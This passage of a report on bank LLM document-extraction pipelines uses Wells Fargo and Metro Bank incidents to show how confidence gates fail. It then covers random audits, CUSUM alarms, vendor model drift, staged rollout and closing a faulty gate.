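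The case also suggests why the public record of such failures is probably incomplete. Kriesel writes that more and more well-known companies contacted him about their scans and that all of them feared publicity. Large companies did not want to circulate the information even internally. Banks have similar reasons to keep quiet about an LLM that misreads documents, especially if they find the errors before a customer or supervisor does.

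### Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool

Wells Fargo used a software tool to decide whether borrowers who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for easier terms. The tool overstated the lawyers' fees for foreclosure, which made some borrowers appear not to qualify. The bank did not charge borrowers the inflated fees, so they could not have found the error on a bill.

Gibbs Law Group, which was suing Wells Fargo, quotes the bank's November 2018 filing in *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018). The errors affected accounts in foreclosure between March 2010 and April 2018. About 870 customers wrongly missed out on a loan modification or repayment plan, and the bank completed foreclosures in about 545 of these cases. Fortune (2018) reported the same totals. The filing doesn't establish that every borrower who lost their home would have kept it with a modification.

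Wells Fargo missed several opportunities to limit the damage. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) states that the bank learned of the problem in late 2013 and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' ability to get modifications. According to the bank's filing, it fixed the first calculation error in October 2015, but the CFPB reports that in March 2018 the bank found it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. The bank added new controls at the end of April.

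Estimates of the harm also grew. In August 2018, the bank had reported about 625 affected customers and 400 foreclosures, and set aside $8 million. By December 2022, it was paying about $77.2 million for roughly 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes, or about $24,000 per account. The categories may not match exactly, so the number of wrong refusals did not necessarily increase fivefold. Still, the first estimate of the cost was clearly much too low.

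The OCC (2021) also found that the bank's decision tools and operational weaknesses had caused errors in its handling of struggling borrowers. It fined the bank $250 million for wider deficiencies in the same programme and for violating an earlier order (OCC news release, 2021). PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that the CFPB has since ended its 2022 order, and Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order* (2025) reports that the OCC has ended its 2021 order.

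A confidence gate would not have caught the error, because the formula produced the wrong fee without any uncertainty. Even an LLM that read every document in the file perfectly would have passed correct values to the same faulty calculation. A bank's validators might also miss the fault today. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, so a bank that tests only what the guidance covers might never test a fee formula.

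The bank needed to recalculate some refusals by hand from the original invoices. It could also have varied the fee within a plausible range, as in the payslip example, to see which refusals became approvals. That would have identified the borrowers most at risk in 2013, when the bank decided the error did no harm. Rerunning the same files after each repair would have shown whether the outcomes were now right.

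The CFPB describes a smaller error with a similar effect. From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and therefore did not assess them for modifications. The bank paid them about $2.4 million. An entry such as "deceased" is critical even though it contains no amount, because it can remove a customer from a process without anyone formally deciding to refuse them.

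### Wells Fargo's account freezes

Human review does not prevent harm if the action that follows is too severe. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to detect possibly fraudulent deposits. When the bank believed one was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers couldn't use their money for at least two weeks on average. The freezes affected more than one million customers, and the bank is to pay them over $160 million.

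In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter". Its order states more precisely that the system picked out accounts "for employee review", so a person was involved, at least formally. In the order, the CFPB objects mainly to the size of the freeze and doesn't say how the problem came to light.

A better score would have reduced the number of false alarms, but each remaining one would still have locked a customer out of their account. If someone with $3,000 in the bank pays in a suspicious cheque for $400, a hold on the cheque protects the bank from losing the $400, whereas a full freeze also leaves the customer without money for rent. The CFPB ordered the bank to use a hold on the deposit, or another limited restraint, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. A bank should therefore decide what happens to the items a gate rejects as carefully as it sets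 the gate's threshold.

### The payments Metro Bank never checked

Metro Bank, a British lender, started using an automated system on June 6, 2016, to look for signs of money laundering. The system received customer, account and transaction records from another database. It rejected any transaction whose account it did not recognise.

According to the FCA's November 2024 notice, a small mismatch in dates disabled this control. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record carried the next day's date. The program that collected the records looked for the previous day's date, so it left the account out. The monitoring system then rejected the customer's transactions until something updated the account record.

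The fault affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion. Metro discovered it in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to a different system, and applied a fix that July. With other data problems included, the bank had failed to monitor over 60 million transactions, about 6% of the total, by December 2020. The FCA fined it £16,675,200 after a 30% discount for settling.

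Junior staff noticed that the system was rejecting records and tried to raise the issue in 2017 and 2018. A committee agreed in January 2018 to review it, but someone removed that decision from the final minutes, and the committee didn't discuss it again until April 2019. The rejected records included internal transfers that needed no monitoring, which made it hard to see how many customer payments were missing.

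The FCA identified no customers who had lost money. The harm was a greater risk that criminals could launder money through the bank undetected. When Metro reviewed the affected customers' accounts, it filed 153 additional reports of suspicious activity and sent 43 notices closing accounts. The first version of this review had its own coding error, which left out more than 1,400 customers, and the bank found the error only because it audited the review.

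To find the fault, the bank had to take transactions from its core banking records and look for them in the monitoring system. If 6% of transactions are missing from that system, a random sample of 49 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. No confidence score could have revealed the fault, because the system produces no score for a record it never processes. Sampling the system's alerts would not have helped either.

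From December 17, 2020, Metro used a simpler check. The source database sent a daily count of its records, and the bank compared it with the total number the monitoring system had accepted and rejected. If the two did not match, the software emailed the financial crime team. Until then, the bank had not known that its 2019 repair was delivering at least 99.7% of the transactions it was meant to monitor.

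An LLM pipeline needs the same count. Suppose customers upload 1,000 payslips and the software can't open 60 because they are password-protected. The gate could still report 60% coverage and a 0.5% accepted error rate for the other 940. The bank would notice the missing payslips only by comparing the number of documents it received with the total it accepted, sent to review or rejected.

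## How is a live gate monitored, changed and switched off?

A bank needs people to check a random sample of the outputs a live gate accepts. It also has to retest the threshold whenever the system or the documents change, and it needs enough reviewers to take the work back if errors increase.

### Why the review queue can't show accepted errors

Reviewers' corrections show how many errors fall below the threshold, but not how many pass it. In the loan example, reviewers receive 470 wrong fields a day and the gate accepts another 30. If a new payslip format raised the accepted errors to 120 and left the queue unchanged, reviewers would make the same number of corrections as before.

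*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) defines e as 1 if an output is wrong and H as 1 if someone checks it. An error gets through when e(1 − H) = 1, but the bank learns the value of e only when H = 1. If nobody checks accepted outputs, the bank has no data on the errors among them.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a related problem for teams that release some changes to an LLM system on automated test scores alone and try out others on users first. In one simulated case, changes improved the scores but not users' results, and a monitor based on the user trials detected this in only 1.7% of runs.

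The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted outputs. As with the test set labels, the auditor should read the value from the page before seeing the LLM's value.

### What 120 checks a day can detect

A 2% sample of the 6,000 fields accepted each day is 120 fields, which cost $60 to check at $0.50 each. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, auditors should find 0.6 errors a day, or three in a working week. If the rate rises to 2%, they should find 2.4 a day.

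Suppose the bank raises an alarm whenever three or more of the day's 120 fields are wrong. At the normal error rate, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is only 2.3%, but over 250 working days the bank should expect five or six. A sequential test avoids this by setting the false-alarm rate for the whole series of daily checks.

One simple version, called a CUSUM chart, keeps a running total S. Each day the bank adds the number of errors found, x, and subtracts one, but never lets the total fall below zero:

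S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − 1), with an alarm when S reaches 4

The table compares this with an alarm that counts each day's errors separately and goes off at four. The figures assume that errors are independent and that auditors catch every error in what they review.

| True error rate | Errors found per day | Days to alarm, four errors in one day | Days to alarm, running total | Wrong fields accepted before the running-total alarm |
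|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (normal) | 0.6 | 309 (false alarm) | 238 (false alarm) | |
| 1% | 1.2 | 30 | 13 | About 800 |
| 2% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | About 410 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | About 390 |

Both rules give roughly one false alarm a year, but the running total detects a small increase more than twice as fast. After a rise to 2%, detection takes 3.4 working days on average, and more than five in about 12% of cases. About 410 wrong fields pass in the meantime, of which about 100 would have passed anyway. A rise to 1% lets through about twice as many wrong fields before the alarm, because detection takes much longer.

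More auditing shortens the delay. If the bank checks 120 fields twice a day, updates the total each time and raises the alarm level to five, it detects a rise to 2% in about two days, after about 250 wrong fields. False alarms then occur about once every 319 working days. The extra auditing costs $60 a day, which is cheap if each error costs $50.

A bank can also limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* does. A simple method starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4 for each wrong field and by 0.985 for each correct one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true error rate stays at 0.5%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. But the score shrinks during good periods, so a fault that begins after several good months could take a long time to detect. The paper's method therefore allows for a change starting at any time. Its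 false-alarm limit assumes the normal error rate is known in advance, but a bank has only an estimate.

### Which fields need more audits?

A 2% audit is too small for critical fields. If the gate accepts 250 account numbers a day, auditing 2% of them means five checks a day, and it would take more than two years to complete the 2,995 error-free checks needed to show an error rate below 0.1%. Auditing 20% would take 60 working days.

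*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends a minimum audit rate in every segment, because the average rate can be adequate even when auditors effectively skip some segments. It also recommends recording each item's probability of being selected for audit, so that analysts can correct for unequal rates.

Suppose a bank audits 2% of accepted fields from familiar templates and 10% from unfamiliar ones. Over ten days, auditors find four errors in 1,100 familiar fields and ten in 500 unfamiliar ones. Each audited familiar field represents 50 accepted fields and each unfamiliar one represents ten, so the estimate is 4 × 50 + 10 × 10 = 300 errors among 60,000 accepted fields, or 0.5%. The raw rate of 14 in 1,600, or 0.9%, is higher because unfamiliar fields have more errors and are audited more often.

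The same audits can test calibration. For each audited field, the bank subtracts the confidence score from the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If accepted fields have an average score of 0.995 but only 98% are correct, the average difference is −0.015, so the scores have become too high.

### Earlier signals, and what they miss

Some signals arrive before an audit has found enough errors to raise an alarm.

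| Signal | What it can show early | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor scans or new layouts that lower scores | Errors with high scores, and opposite changes in two document types |
| Distribution of scores | A gradual loss of image quality, or a fault in the scorer | Wrong answers whose scores stay high |
| Unfamiliar templates | New payroll software or a new kind of document | New errors on familiar templates |
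| Disagreement between models | An update that affects only one of them | Mistakes that both models make |
| Reviewer corrections | A general fall in the LLM's accuracy | Errors above the threshold, and careless reviewing |
| Customer complaints | Harmful errors that customers notice | Errors in the customer's favour or in figures the customer never sees |

In the earlier example, where the LLM's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, coverage drops by less than three percentage points, but the number of wrong fields in the queue doubles from 470 to 940. Corrections are therefore the clearer signal, though they would not show a fault that produced only confident errors.

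Ordinary IT monitoring doesn't help much either, because tools that track only software errors and response times can't detect a drop in answer quality (*AI Assurance*, 2026). None of the signals in the table measures the accepted error rate, so they can't replace the audit. But a bank can use them to decide when to audit more heavily, for instance by doubling the checks on a document type whose coverage has moved outside its usual range.

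### Which changes can void a threshold?

The bank tested its threshold on one combination of documents, scanner, LLM, prompt and scorer, so a change to any of them can make the test result out of date. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), new model versions, edited prompts and updated document collections can alter a product's behaviour without any change to its own code.

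Some changes are easy to overlook, such as a scanner update that may compress images more. In the OCBC design, the layout check searches a collection that grows with each processed document, so the evidence behind the score changes even when nobody edits the software. The bank could save dated copies of the collection and retest on a schedule.

Even a small change to a prompt's wording needs a test. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the same borrower and classification rules in five differently worded prompts. The correct answer was medium risk, but how often the model gave it depended strongly on the wording. With one prompt, some responses began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. That prompt was 100% correct when the whole response was counted, but software that reads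 only the first line could record the wrong rating.

*AI Assurance* ranks changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of change, and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. The bank would run the new model with the old prompt, the old model with the new prompt, and then both new versions together. If accuracy falls only in the last test, the two changes interact badly.

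### Comparing the old and new systems

Before an update, the bank should rerun its labelled test set and compare the gate's decisions. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that two versions choose a different outcome for the same request:

D = P[old decision ≠ new decision]

Suppose the old system accepts 1,800 of 3,000 test fields and the new one accepts 1,850. Coverage rises only slightly, from 60% to 61.7%. But if 100 fields moved from acceptance to review and 150 moved from review to acceptance, D is 250/3,000, or 8.3%, and someone should inspect those 250 fields.

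*RADE* notes that D does not detect a change of content when the decision stays the same. If both versions accept a salary but the new one reads €2,400 instead of €3,400, the difference does not affect D. The bank must therefore also compare the values with the labels. It should also add recent documents to the test, because a new version may do well on a test set that no longer resembles the bank's work.

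The bank can then run the old and new systems on live documents while using only the old one's results. People need to check only the fields where the values or the gate's decisions differ. Fields where both match can't affect the comparison, because the two systems are either both right or both wrong.

Suppose the systems differ on 1,500 of 100,000 fields over ten days. Checks find 40 errors that only the new system accepted and 70 that only the old one did. The new system therefore accepted 30 fewer errors. The bank still needs the random audit to estimate the new system's total errors, because both systems may have accepted other errors that nobody checked.

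### When a vendor updates its model

A bank that rents an LLM can often pin the version, which means requesting a fixed, named version instead of the newest one. This prevents some unexpected changes, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) warns that a vendor may still change the software, hardware or model behind a pinned version. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model in a vendor's compliance documents may therefore not be the one customers are using.

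*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, while the service kept the same name. The drop was partly due to extra formatting around the code. A bank's software could fail in a similar way if an update added a currency symbol to a field that should contain only a number.

A bank can reasonably ask its vendor for:

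- a pinned version with a stated retirement date
- notice of changes to the model, its safety filters and the software that runs it
- a period when both versions are available, long enough to test and label
- a record of the version that answered each request
- the same commitments from any other company whose LLM the product uses

A bank that is a small customer may not get all of this, but it can still send a fixed set of documents through the system every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. *Test Before You Deploy* also proposes automatic checks that block an update if it breaks a written rule, such as a required output format. The bank can use these checks only if it controls when the update takes effect.

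An LLM's answers to the same request can vary, so one changed answer proves little. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, of the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose repeating each request many times and comparing the shares of each answer. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no answers in common.

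For example, an LLM might read a smudged salary as €3,400 in 90 of 100 attempts and as €2,400 in the other 10. After an update, the counts are 70 and 30. The distance between the two sets of answers is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Calculating it requires only the answers, so it works with a closed model. However, it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and rare errors may not appear in the sample. The repeated calls also cost money.

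Where the vendor provides token probabilities, they can reveal smaller changes more cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, provided them. These probabilities vary slightly between runs, so the bank has to test for a shift in them rather than treat every difference as an update.

### Opening the gate in stages

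No bank appears to have published an account in 2025 or 2026 of how it opened, monitored and closed a live LLM gate. Jin and colleagues mention mandatory sample checks but give no audit rates or results. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested their method on borrower classification and album recommendations, not on a live system. The stages below are therefore suggestions, and their audit rates are invented.

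| Stage | What the gate does | Share of accepted fields audited | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Records its decisions, but people review every field | 20% | Accepted fields meet their error limits |
| One document type | Accepts non-critical fields from typed payslips | 20% | Four weeks without a confirmed alarm |
| More document types | Adds one type at a time, then critical fields | 5%, critical fields 20% | The same for each addition |
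| Normal operation | Accepts all approved fields | 2%, critical fields 20% | |

The bank needs separate audits even during full review, because reviewers miss errors too. Opening the gate for one document type at a time limits the damage from a fault and makes its source easier to find.

### Closing the gate

Closing the gate should be easier than opening it. The shift manager, the system's owner and the independent validator should each be able to close it immediately, without approval. Reopening it should require evidence that the fault is gone and approval from someone who isn't responsible for cutting review costs. An audit alarm can close the gate automatically for the affected document type while staff investigate.

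The bank also has to deal with the fields the gate has already accepted. If an alarm comes 3.4 days after the error rate rose to 2%, the gate has accepted about 20,400 fields since the rise. Rechecking them at one minute each takes 340 hours. Staff should start with payments they can still stop and refusals they can still reverse. They may have to recheck earlier fields too, since the bank won't know exactly when the fault began.

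Staffing is the hardest part of the fallback. At one minute per field and seven hours a day, the normal queue of 4,000 fields takes ten reviewers, and reviewing all 10,000 fields takes 24. With only ten reviewers, the backlog grows by 5,800 fields a day, so a five-day closure would leave 29,000 fields waiting. After reopening, the ten reviewers could clear only 200 backlogged fields a day on top of the normal queue, which would take 145 working days.

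A bank that cuts its review staff to match the gate's normal queue will face strong pressure to keep a faulty gate open. It could train staff from other departments and have them review real documents regularly. If an update caused the fault, it could also return to an earlier version, provided the vendor still offers it. Closing the gate for only one document type with 1,000 accepted fields a day would take two or three extra reviewers. If these measures don't provide enough capacity, the bank should accept slower processing, since rushed reviewers will miss more errors.

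### How US guidance applies to each step

Under the division described earlier, SR 26-2 applies to the statistical scorer and the threshold, while the OCC's framework is more relevant to the LLM. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's text of SR 26-2 and Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework. Neither document requires these steps.

| Step | SR 26-2, for the scorer and threshold | OCC framework, for the LLM |
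|---|---|---|
| Audit and alarm | Monitor whether the model performs as expected when clients, products or data change | Match metrics, thresholds and escalation to the consequences and rate of change |
| New document type | Analyse the new use and review existing controls | Reassess the use and its permitted limits after a material change |
| Vendor update | Keep monitoring vendor models and comparing outputs with outcomes | Adapt validation to models that vendors update continuously |
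| Closure and fallback | Have procedures for responding to problems, then adjust or redevelop the model | For riskier uses, document and test suspension, recovery and remediation |
| Change log | Keep documentation that helps track recommendations, responses and exceptions | Report significant changes, control exceptions and incidents internally |

The OCC (2026) intends to update its framework regularly, so the bank should also check for new versions.

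The change log should record every version of the LLM, prompt, scanner settings, scorer and threshold, with its dates of use, test results and approver. It should also record every alarm, including false alarms, and each closure and reopening of the gate. If a customer disputes a loan refusal a year later, staff can then find out which version processed the payslip and which other customers' documents it processed.
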